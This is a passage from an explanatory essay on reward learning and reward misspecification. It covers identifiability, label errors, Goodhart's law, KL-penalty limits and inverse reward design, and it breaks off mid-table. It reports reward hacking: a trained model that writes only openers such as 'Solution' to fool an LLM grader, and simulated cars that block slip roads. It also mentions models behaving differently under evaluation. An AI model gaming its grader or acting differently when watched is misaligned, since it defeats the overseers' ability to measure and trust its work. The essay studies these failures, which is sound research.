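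An experimenter who can build any environment needs only a few to determine an agent's rewards, because the number needed grows with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error the experimenter will tolerate. The experimenter first pairs off the states and has the agent choose between the two in each pair. Each experiment halves the candidates for the best state, so finding the best of 1,000 states takes about 10 experiments, and finding the worst takes about 10 more. In every remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best state and the worst. Adjusting the odds seven times, for all the states at once, determines each reward to within a hundredth of the full range.

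This requires an agent that is exactly optimal, a view of its whole policy, and complete control over its surroundings, which Amin and Singh call unrealistic. For an experimenter with a fixed menu of environments, they propose always choosing the one guaranteed to shrink the set of candidate rewards the most, and they prove that this needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy. They also simulated a grid of 100 squares in which one square was worth 10 and five were worth 1. With only one maze, even the best method they tried gave an estimate that was off by more than 5 for some square.

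Repeating the same demonstration does not settle what it left undecided. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) describes a maze with three goal squares and some lava. An expert who starts from the same place always walks to the nearest goal, so a thousand demonstrations give no information about the other two. When an algorithm chose a new maze for each demonstration, it located all three goals and most of the lava after three rounds.

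Restricting the kind of agent can also help. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, resolves the ambiguity for agents with entropy regularization, which also earn reward for keeping their choices random. Such an agent sometimes takes its second-best action, and how often it does so shows how close that action is in value to the best one, whereas an optimal agent's choices show only which action is better.

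### When the environment changes

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what unlimited data of different kinds would leave undecided about the reward. It groups together rewards that would have produced the same data. If every reward in a group leads to the same decisions in deployment, it doesn't matter which one the learner picks. For most kinds of data, the choice doesn't matter as long as the designers want an optimal policy for the environment the data came from.

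Two reward functions that lead to the same behavior in one environment can lead to different behavior when the environment changes. Suppose that pulling a door shut makes the latch catch 80% of the time. The designers value a latched door at 10 and an unlatched one at 0, so pulling is worth 8 on average. Sliding the bolt takes longer and is worth a sure 5. A robot that valued latched doors at 7.5, unlatched ones at 10 and the bolt at 5 would behave the same way, since it would also value pulling at 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 8. In a building with worn latches that catch only 20% of the time, pulling is worth 2 to the designers, so they would want the robot to slide the bolt. The robot would value pulling at 9.5 and keep doing it.

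Skalse and colleagues prove this for any training and deployment environments in which some actions have different outcome probabilities. For any average values chosen for those actions in deployment, some reward produces them while still giving every action its correct average value in training. This affects every kind of data that a learner could calculate from the average values of actions, including demonstrations by an optimal agent.

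Asking people to compare outcomes avoids the difficulty in the example, because anyone would say that a latched door is better than an unlatched one. Skalse and colleagues consider a labeller who compares all possible stretches of behaviour and makes more mistakes when two of them are close in value. Unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward for everything that can happen in the training environment, but they don't constrain it at all for events that are impossible there. A labeller who never made a mistake would reveal less, since only the error rate shows how much better one option is than another.

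Restricting the candidate rewards removes some of this freedom. If the reward can depend only on the current state and the chosen action, not on what happens next, the learner can no longer shift value from one outcome to another, and the general result no longer applies. Designers who impose this restriction assume that their own goal fits it.

An observer who knows an AI system's goal may still be unable to predict what it will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that the observer knows the goal, and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions in training and does whatever it believes is best. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the result. It then has to treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a good level.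 Two models of the hidden causes fit all the training data equally well. Under one, treatment A succeeds for 20% of the new patients and treatment B for 80%, while under the other, A succeeds for 80% and B for 40%. The observer cannot tell which model the system has learned, and so cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for ruling out an action after a shift. In the simplest case, the observer knows that a share q of the patients already had good blood pressure in training and has no other information about them. For everyone else, the observer must allow that B might always fail and A might always succeed. The observer can therefore rule out A only if B's lead among patients with good blood pressure is greater than (1 − q)/q. If q is 90%, a lead of just over 11 percentage points is enough. In the example q is 40%, so the lead would have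 to be more than 150 points, which is impossible. No lead is large enough when q is a half or less, so a condition that appeared in one training case in 1,000 is far too rare. The bound is pessimistic, though, because it allows for every conceivable hidden cause, and an observer who can exclude some of them can predict more.

### Telling goals from mistakes

Most of these results assume that the agent is optimal, or that it errs in some known way. Without such an assumption, a robot that learns from a night guard who never tests the latches can't tell what the guard wants. The guard may want every door secured but overlook broken latches, or may only want the doors to look shut and be very good at achieving that. The rounds are the same in both cases, and moving the guard to other buildings wouldn't help, because the guard would walk past the broken latches there too.

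Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person's behaviour into a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. They assume the learner knows the person's complete policy and the environment. Every possible reward still fits, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the observed behaviour regardless. If the learner has no other information, then whatever it does, some reward that fits the evidence gives it a regret at least half the worst possible.

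The usual way out is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward, and find three absurd explanations that come close to being the simplest:

- The guard values nothing and walks the rounds anyway.
- The guard earns a reward for each step of exactly these rounds, and takes whichever step pays most at once.
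- The guard loses reward for each step of exactly these rounds, and takes whichever step pays least.

A program can construct any of these explanations by running a sensible one to get the guard's behaviour and then adding a few instructions, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest explanation. The same method can turn an explanation in which the guard wants the doors secured and is fairly good at securing them into one in which the guard wants them open and is correspondingly bad at achieving that. The two explanations are about equally simple, but they would lead a robot to do opposite things.

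The proof assumes a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, and it would fail in a language contrived to make the sensible explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because it would need details such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for chocolate as opposed to wine. But the absurd explanations also have to reproduce all of a person's complicated behaviour, and the sensible one might still be the shortest way to do so. Physicists could likewise replace their laws with a list of every event, but few of them conclude that simplicity is a useless guide.

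The guard who wants the doors open is harder to dismiss, because that result doesn't depend on the conjecture. A designer could exclude this guard by assuming that people are better than chance at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. They note that people must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want, but that nobody can learn them from behaviour alone. Assuming a particular planner narrows the possible rewards much further, but assuming the wrong one leads the robot to infer the wrong reward. If the robot assumes that the guard makes only random slips, it will take a career of ignoring latches as strong evidence that latches don't matter.

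### The chance of missing a rare case

The theorems above mostly allow unlimited data. With a finite sample, a case may be missing simply because it is rare. If each door independently has a probability p of a broken latch, a sample of n doors contains no broken latches with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses the original rate of 1 door in 1,000. Its last column gives the failure rate that a designer can rule out after testing the robot on n random doors and finding them all secure afterwards.

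| Doors sampled | Chance that no door has a broken latch | Failure rate excluded by n clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | above about 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% | above about 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 5% | above about 0.1% |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01% | above about 0.03% |

The last column uses the same formula to find p, which is now the unknown rate at which the robot leaves doors unsecured. The designer solves for the p at which n clean trials would have a 5% chance of happening, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run would have been less than 5% likely, which is why statisticians call this value a 95% upper bound. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/n, because that probability would also depend on what the designer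 believed before the test.

Ruling out a rare but costly failure takes a very large number of trials. If each theft costs 10,000 euros, 3,000 trials without a failure are still compatible with an expected loss of 10 euros per door. To lower that bound to 0.05 euros, the cost of the doors left ajar, the designers would need to show that the failure rate is below 5 in a million, which takes 600,000 trials without a failure.

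The rule also holds only if the trials are independent. If the 3,000 doors come from 30 buildings, and every door within a building has the same make and age of latch, the designers have seen closer to 30 cases than 3,000, and the bound is about 10%.

A distribution shift is a more serious problem, because the 3/n bound applies only to the mixture of doors in the test. Suppose the robot fails on every broken latch and on no other door. It will pass every trial in the new building, where no latches are broken, however long the test lasts, but it will fail half the time in a warehouse where half the latches are broken. If the designers know that no kind of door is more than k times as common in deployment as in the test, the failure rate can grow by at most a factor of k, and the bound becomes 3k/n. With 3,000 failure-free trials and k = 10, the bound is 1%. No value of k is large enough if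 deployment includes a kind of door that was absent from the test.

The evaluation and deployment distributions may differ because the model is being tested in one and not the other. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) compares evaluating a model's behaviour with testing software from the outside, where a clean result covers only the code paths the testers ran. If the model behaves differently when it is being evaluated, even a very large number of clean trials may not determine how it behaves elsewhere.

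### Wrong labels

Mislabelled examples can hide the rare cases that do appear. A reward model might learn from a million labelled photographs of doors, 1,000 of which show a broken latch. If labellers make random errors 1% of the time, there will be about 10,000 wrong labels, compared with 1,000 distinguishing cases. About 10 of the wrong labels will be on doors with broken latches.

A model that learned "secured" would disagree with the 10,000 wrong labels, for an accuracy of 99.0%. A model that learned "flush with frame" would disagree with the 9,990 wrong labels on ordinary doors and the 990 correct ones on broken latches, for an accuracy of 98.9%. A designer is unlikely to worry about a difference of 0.1 percentage points. Reviewing the second model's disagreements one by one might not help much either, because 91% of them are labelling errors. If the designer cleans the data by deleting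 every example that this model gets wrong, almost all the evidence about broken latches will be deleted too.

But among the 1,000 photographs of broken latches, 990 labels favour "secured" and 10 favour "flush with frame". Random errors hide this difference in the overall score, but they don't make the wrong goal fit better than the right one.

Systematic labelling errors can make the wrong goal fit the training data better than the intended one. If labellers cannot see from a photograph that a latch is broken, they will label all 1,000 flush doors with broken latches as secured, and "flush with frame" will fit the labels better than "secured" does. An overall error rate of only 0.1% is enough to mislabel every case that distinguishes the two goals. Friedl and colleagues distinguish random mistakes, which may leave the right goal optimal, from mistakes that a system can learn to predict.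 They prove that when an evaluator makes predictable mistakes in training, every agent that is optimal in training gives the answers the evaluator would give instead of the true ones. Collecting more labels from the same people only reinforces these mistakes.

### Choosing which cases to label

A designer who suspects that the robot is only trying to make the sensor read closed can break a latch deliberately. This takes a few minutes with a screwdriver, while random sampling takes 1,000 doors on average to find a broken latch. If "secure the door" and "make the sensor read closed" are the only hypotheses left, a correct label on that door shows which is right. With a 1% chance of a random labelling error and no initial preference between the hypotheses, the odds after one label are 99 to 1. A matching label from an independent labeller raises them to 9,801 to 1. Labelling another thousand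 doors with sound latches instead would leave the odds at 1 to 1.

With more hypotheses, the best case to label is one that divides them evenly. If each label halves the number remaining, 10 labels are enough to pick out one hypothesis from 1,000. In the smiley example, labeling an indoor smiley would have excluded two of the four remaining concepts, but labeling another smiling person would have excluded none.

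The choice should also depend on how serious an error would be. Kleine Buening and colleagues look for the environment where the best policy, based on what the learner knows so far, has the largest expected loss of reward, and ask the expert for a demonstration there. This avoids using the expert's time on details that no good policy depends on. If the expected loss falls to zero in every available environment, the learner's average estimate of the reward leads to optimal behaviour in all of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove related results for agents that train on the levels where their regret is highest. A system can also treat its written reward as evidence about the goal and ask about cases its designers may not have considered.

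None of these methods can choose a case to test a hypothesis that nobody has put on the list. A designer who thinks only about latches will not build a door with a sound latch and a rotten frame. Training also changes a network in small steps rather than by crossing hypotheses off a list, so one photograph among a million may hardly change it. Designers who have found the right case may therefore have to include it many times, or give it extra weight, before the network learns from it.

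## Formal results: how optimisation makes rare cases common

Random sampling finds rare cases slowly, but a system that searches for high scores may find them quickly. Suppose the door robot chooses its plan for the night by comparing the scores of several candidates. Most candidates are ordinary routes through the building, and their scores correctly match their value to the designers, which ranges from 0 to 1. In 1 plan in 1,000, the robot tapes magnets to the door frames so that the sensors always read "closed". Such a plan scores 2 but is worth 0 to the designers.

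If the robot draws n plans at random, the chance that at least one uses magnets is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. If it draws any that do, it picks one of them. Otherwise it picks the best ordinary route, which is worth n/(n + 1) on average when all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely.

| Plans compared | Chance of choosing a magnet plan | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
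| 10 | 1% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 3% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.63 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The true value peaks at about 30 plans and then falls, while the score keeps rising, so a designer who watched only the score would miss the decline.

Tests on randomly chosen plans give little protection when an optimiser picks the best of many plans. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 random plans without a failure exclude a failure rate above about 0.1%. But choosing the best of N plans can make a rare kind of plan up to N times as common. The bound therefore rises to about 1% for the best of 10, and to about 100% for the best of 1,000, which excludes nothing.

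This can happen even if the system never explicitly compares plans. If a policy happens to use the magnets once during reinforcement learning, training may reinforce that behaviour until the robot uses them every night.

### Goodhart's law and its forms

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Goodhart's law* is now usually stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

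In the *regressional* form, the score is the true value plus random error, so selecting for a high score also selects for a large error. If both follow normal distributions, the share of an above-average score that reflects true value is σ²ᵥ/(σ²ᵥ + σ²ₑ), where σ²ᵥ is the variance of the true value and σ²ₑ that of the error. When the variances are equal, a plan that scores 4 points above average is expected to be only 2 points better than average. Higher-scoring plans are still better on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and treats the regressional form as the easiest to deal with because the designer can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to discount the score.

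In the *extremal* form, selection leads to unfamiliar conditions where the old relationship between score and value no longer holds. Sometimes the designers' formula was only an approximation. Suppose they watch a robot check up to 20 doors an hour and conclude that its value equals d, the number of doors it checks per hour. If the true value is d − d²/400, because a hurried robot misses things, the formula is off by only 1 at 20 doors an hour, but at 400 the true value is zero. In other cases the relationship itself changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. *Embedded Agency* notes that such changes are harder to anticipate because they can be sudden.

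In Manheim and Garrabrant's other two forms, someone intervenes in the system. In the *causal* form, an action changes the measure without a corresponding change in the goal, as with the magnets. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a less obvious example. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and a policy trained on it may write longer answers that are no better. In the *adversarial* form, another agent exploits the measure for its own goals.

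### Attributes left out of the objective

A score can be correct about everything it measures and still lead to a bad result if it leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world where several attributes that people value compete for limited resources. The designers give the system an objective that mentions only some of these attributes.

In their example, a content recommendation platform has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. People value the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. The figures below assume that no attribute can fall below zero and that the platform starts with high diversity and well-being.

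| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Rewarded total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Partly optimised | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimised | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first because the platform was neglecting revenue and engagement. It then diverts resources from diversity and well-being until neither has any left. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles in a final state, every attribute the objective omits is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the system could still move some resources from it to a rewarded attribute.

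The minimum need not be disastrous, and in this example people end up only 1.9 points worse off than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give two conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first is roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable, which tends to hold when each further gain in an attribute is worth less or takes more resources. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If both hold, optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level, however the system optimises.

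The model assumes that maintaining every omitted attribute uses resources the system could spend elsewhere. The system has no reason to reduce an attribute that takes no resources to maintain. But designers may not know which attributes are safe to omit. If well-being never came close to zero before optimisation, their data contain no evidence of what would happen if it did.

### Low training error, high regret

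Reward models usually look accurate on average, but an average can hide a large error on a rare option. Suppose the average size of a reward model's errors in training is ε, and every option makes up at least a share m of the training data. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring option then has a regret of at most ε/m. The agent takes a worse option only if the model scores that option too high or the best one too low, and its regret is at most the sum of these two errors. If that sum were more than ε/m, the two errors alone would push the average above ε.

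With 1,000 equally common plans, one of which uses magnets, m is 1/1,000. The model is wrong by 2 on one plan and right about the rest, so ε is only 0.002. The bound on regret is then 2, which allows the actual regret of about 1, the largest possible in this example. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, the designers would need an average error below 0.0001. A low enough training error does guarantee low regret, but the error required depends on how rare the rarest option is. A language model can write so many different answers that m is practically zero.

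A high correlation is no more reassuring. Over plans drawn at random, the robot's score and the true value have a correlation of 0.98. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that designers usually come to trust a proxy because of this kind of correlation. They imagine or observe some ordinary behaviour (the *base policy*) and choose a reward that correlates with what they want under that behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* defines *reward hacking* as optimising such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the base policy did.

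In one simulation, a few self-driving cars join human drivers on a motorway. Under normal driving, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys, so average speed looks like a sensible reward. Cars trained on it learned to block the slip roads, which sped up traffic on the motorway but stopped the cars behind them from getting on at all. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a slip road indefinitely, so the normal driving data contained almost no sign of the problem.

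The table gives the true reward (higher is better) in all five of Laidlaw and colleagues' environments. In the penalised runs, they subtracted an amount that grew as the policy moved away from the base policy.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, best penalty tried | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
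| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Unrestricted optimisation did worse than the base policy every time, and optimisation with a suitable penalty always did better. However, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty by looking at the true reward, which designers normally can't see. For the language model, the "true" reward was only a larger reward model, and they found that a policy could exploit that too.

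They also prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. With gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy, and r the correlation between the two rewards,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. If the new policy always takes an option that the base policy takes with probability p, then χ² is 1/p − 1. The base policy chooses the magnets 1 time in 1,000, so always choosing them gives a χ² of 999. The proxy gain is 5.1, but the square-root term in the bound is 6.8. With a correlation of 0.98, the bound therefore allows a loss of 1.74 standard deviations, and the actual loss is 1.73.

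### Penalties for leaving the original policy

Developers of language models often use a similar penalty with a different measure of distance. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, where a language model learns from a reward model trained on people's judgements, the usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the original model. This is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become.

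The best policy under this penalty multiplies each output's original probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one. A smaller λ means a weaker penalty. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, where the reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature that raters happened to like.

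| Output | Original probability | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad but attractive | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The original model's average acceptability is 0.743, and reward and acceptability correlate positively. At λ = 0.03, the formula raises the average to 0.86, mainly by replacing mediocre outputs with good ones. At λ = 0.005, the bad output makes up 69% of the model's outputs, and the average is 0.55. As λ approaches zero, the bad output's share approaches 100% and the average falls toward 0.4. Its reward is only 0.02 higher than the good output's, but a weak enough penalty magnifies any difference.

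Gans suggests that when objectives may change, developers should leave the original model broad and select among its outputs afterwards. This lets them change the objective later, but it doesn't fix a wrong reward. If they draw enough outputs and select with the same reward, they will still pick a bad one.

A strong enough penalty works in that example. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether such a penalty works in general depends on how often the reward model makes extremely large errors. They write the reward as true value plus error. An error distribution is *light-tailed* if the probability of an error larger than t falls at least as fast as some exponential, such as e⁻ᵗ, and *heavy-tailed* if that probability falls more slowly than every exponential, as t⁻³ does.

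A policy can raise its average reward by about 10 by producing an output with an error of size t in a fraction 10/t of cases. The last two columns show the unweighted KL penalty for this change.

| Size of error, t | How often the policy must use it | KL if the tail is t⁻³ | KL if the tail is e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

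When the reward error is heavy-tailed, the KL penalty shrinks towards zero as the policy uses rarer and more extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy can therefore earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL penalty. If the true value is light-tailed, a policy that close to the original can't be much better than it, so all the extra reward comes from error. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, although the theorem only shows that the designers gain nothing, not that they end up worse off.

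The opposite happens if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit. The best policy's true value then grows without limit as developers relax the penalty. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a similar split without any penalty. Normally distributed errors have only a weak effect, but when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the highest scores correlate negatively with true value.

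Independence is a demanding assumption, and it is not enough for errors to average zero at every level of quality. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true value is normally distributed, scores are exact for unusually good and unusually bad outputs, and mediocre outputs receive large random errors. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large positive errors, so selecting for high scores gives an average true value of zero, the same as choosing at random.

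Kwa and colleagues' measurements were more reassuring than the heavy-tailed theorem. They examined the scores that two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized, gave to tens of thousands of texts, and the distributions looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for high-scoring strings of text. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would have gained a few hundredths of a point in reward while adding about 13 units of KL divergence. But in experiments like those in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, true reward eventually fell as a policy optimised a small reward model. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are light-tailed but not independent of true reward, so that whatever makes the reward model overrate an answer also makes the answer worse.

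Laidlaw and colleagues' χ² divergence is a stricter measure than KL divergence. For the heavy-tailed policies in the last table, it is about 100t, so it rises from 10,000 to 100 million while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing the situations two policies reach, not only the actions they take. In the insulin simulation, a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the base policy took similar actions at each step, but the patients' glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but they can differ for an agent that takes many steps.

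### Graders that accept empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a real case in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a language model to answer questions, with a second language model as grader. The grader received each question, the correct answer and the trained model's response, and gave a reward if the response matched the answer. During one run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The trained model had stopped solving problems and was writing only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the grader marked correct.

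Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of graders on five sets of questions, using ten near-empty responses that contained no answer. Some were just a punctuation mark or a blank space. The table shows how often graders accepted these responses and how well the same graders agreed with people on 500 ordinary ones. Cohen's kappa measures this agreement and is 1 when it is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

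| Grader | Agreement with people | Near-empty responses accepted, average | Worst response and question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues' retrained 7B grader | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The judgements of Qwen2.5-72B, the grader in the failed run, matched human judgements almost as well as GPT-4o's did. An ordinary accuracy check would have given little warning of the failure, because models seldom answered a problem with only the word "Solution" until training made that response the usual one. This failure was easy to notice, but the responses might have looked fine if the grader had instead rewarded confident but wrong answers of normal length.

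Larger graders were not reliably safer. Among the Qwen models, the 7B and 14B versions had both good agreement and low false acceptance, while the 32B and 72B versions accepted more empty responses. Having the grader reason step by step and take a majority vote over five attempts reduced the 72B model's average false acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7B model's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question, so that the grader saw only the response and the correct answer, nearly eliminated the 72B model's errors on three sets of mathematics problems, but only reduced its rate from 62.3% to 50.1% on one set of general questions.

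Retraining the grader worked best. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The fragments did not include the test responses, so the grader had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases. But Zhao and colleagues already knew what kind of response to exclude, and they note that other phrases, such as those that signal checking or backtracking later in a solution, might cause similar errors.

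A later measurement suggests that hand-picked responses understate the problem. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) used an automated search to find short responses that fool graders, and reported false acceptance rates above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of grader and question set. All six graders were open models, and newer ones may be more resistant.

### Limits, better graders and favourable conditions

The robot could optimise less by choosing at random from the best-scoring 10% of plans instead of always taking the best. No kind of plan could then become more than 10 times as common, so magnets would make up only 1% of its choices and the average true value would be 0.94, as good as the best row of the first table. Choosing from the top 1% would raise the share of magnets to 10% and lower the average to 0.90. The drawback is that the robot can't make much use of an excellent plan that is as rare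 as the magnets, because the same limit applies to it.

The right amount of optimisation also depends on how common false scores are, which designers rarely know. If a fraction p of plans has a false score, the best number of plans to compare is about 1/√p, which gives an average true value of about 1 − 2√p. A grader that cut false scores from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 would raise the best number of plans from about 30 to about 300, and the average true value from 0.94 to 0.99. Better graders therefore make more optimisation safe, but in this example cutting false scores a hundredfold allows only ten times as much search.

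Designers can also correct the objective as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if people keep updating it to cover the attributes that matter most at the current margin, the system improves things at each step. This result requires that the system change the world slowly enough for people to react, not waste resources, and not interfere with the updates. If the system may waste resources, the only instruction that is safe in the worst case is to switch off immediately. They also prove that if the system can hold every unmentioned attribute constant, repeated updates lead to the best possible state, but it is hard to hold an attribute constant when nobody has listed it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that the best policy for a reward repaired with feedback does no worse than the reference policy.

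More optimisation is safe without any of these measures if large errors are impossible. When no option's score is wrong by more than δ, the highest-scoring option is never more than 2δ worse than the best one, however many options the agent compares. Chess comes close to meeting this condition because its rules decide who won. Laidlaw and colleagues object that in many realistic cases a proxy can be wrong by any amount in some states, so designers would have to show that δ is small for their own system.

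The theorems also don't imply that training will find every false score. Kwa and colleagues point out that their heavy-tailed policies are only some of those that earn a high reward, and that the result depends on how training proceeds. Training also can't reinforce something the policy never tries. If only one possible answer in a trillion gets a falsely high score, a run that samples a million answers will probably miss it, unless similar high-scoring answers lead the policy there step by step. A longer run or a more capable model may still find it, so finding no false scores at one level of optimisation is weak evidence that a higher level won't find any.

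## Simulated robots that treat the written reward as evidence

A robot that takes its written reward literally will pursue a high score even when it comes from something the designer didn't want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that robots should instead treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. Designers write a reward with particular environments in mind, so it is good evidence of what they want in those environments but weak evidence elsewhere. People interpret each other's words in a similar way. If someone says "some of the apples are red", we usually conclude that some aren't, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so.

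In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass. She wants it to get there quickly and stay off the grass, and writes a reward that achieves this on her training maps. None of the maps contains lava, so she doesn't think to penalise it. When the robot later encounters lava, the written reward gives it no reason to go round.

### From the written reward to the intended one

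The reward for a route is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of squares of grass it crosses. Call the weights Alice writes w̃, and the weights that would express what she really wants w\*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour in training that is good by her true standards:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\*ᵀφ(ξ)]), with ξ drawn from π(ξ | w̃, M̃).

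- M̃ is the training environment.
- ξ is a route, and φ(ξ) is the list of its features.
- π(ξ | w̃, M̃) is the probability that the robot takes route ξ in training if Alice writes w̃.
- w\*ᵀφ(ξ) is the true reward of the route, and E is the average over the routes the robot might take.
- β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. If β is 0 she picks one at random, and if it is very large she almost always picks the best.
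- The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate w that might be the true weights:

P(w\* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the robot's prior belief in the candidate, and φ̃ is the average list of features that the written reward produces in training. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward Alice could have written. Without it, a candidate that gave every route a high reward would look likely whatever Alice wrote.

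Z(w) is hard to compute because it has a term for every reward Alice could have written, and each term requires solving a planning problem to find how the robot would have behaved in training under that reward. With 20 features and 10 possible values for each weight, there are 10²⁰ such rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. In one, they summed over a random sample of rewards instead of all of them. In the other, they applied inverse reinforcement learning as if Alice had demonstrated β routes like those her reward produces in training.

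### Lava that costs 0 or 10

Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, and the robot considers two hypotheses: lava adds no penalty, or it adds a penalty of 10 per square. The robot initially gives the second hypothesis a probability of 5%. Alice can write a lava penalty of either 0 or 10, β is 1, and the robot always takes the best route for the reward she writes. She writes a lava penalty of 0.

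If the training map has no lava, both written rewards lead to the same route, so Alice is equally likely to write either one, whichever hypothesis is true, and the robot's belief stays at 5%. The routes would differ if the training map had a 6-step route across one lava square and an 8-step route around it. Writing "lava costs 0" would send the robot across, for a true reward of −6 if lava is harmless and −16 if it isn't. Writing "lava costs 10" would send it around, for a true reward of −8 either way.

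| Training map | Chance that Alice writes "lava costs 0" if it does cost 0 | Chance that she writes it if lava costs 10 | Robot's belief afterwards that lava costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lava | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Lava on the shortest route | 88% | 0.03% | 0.002% |

The same written reward is therefore strong evidence that lava is harmless if Alice trained with lava, and no evidence if she didn't.

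Now suppose she trained without lava, and the robot faces the same two routes in deployment.

| Route | Reward if lava costs 0 | Reward if lava costs 10 | Average, given a 5% belief | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
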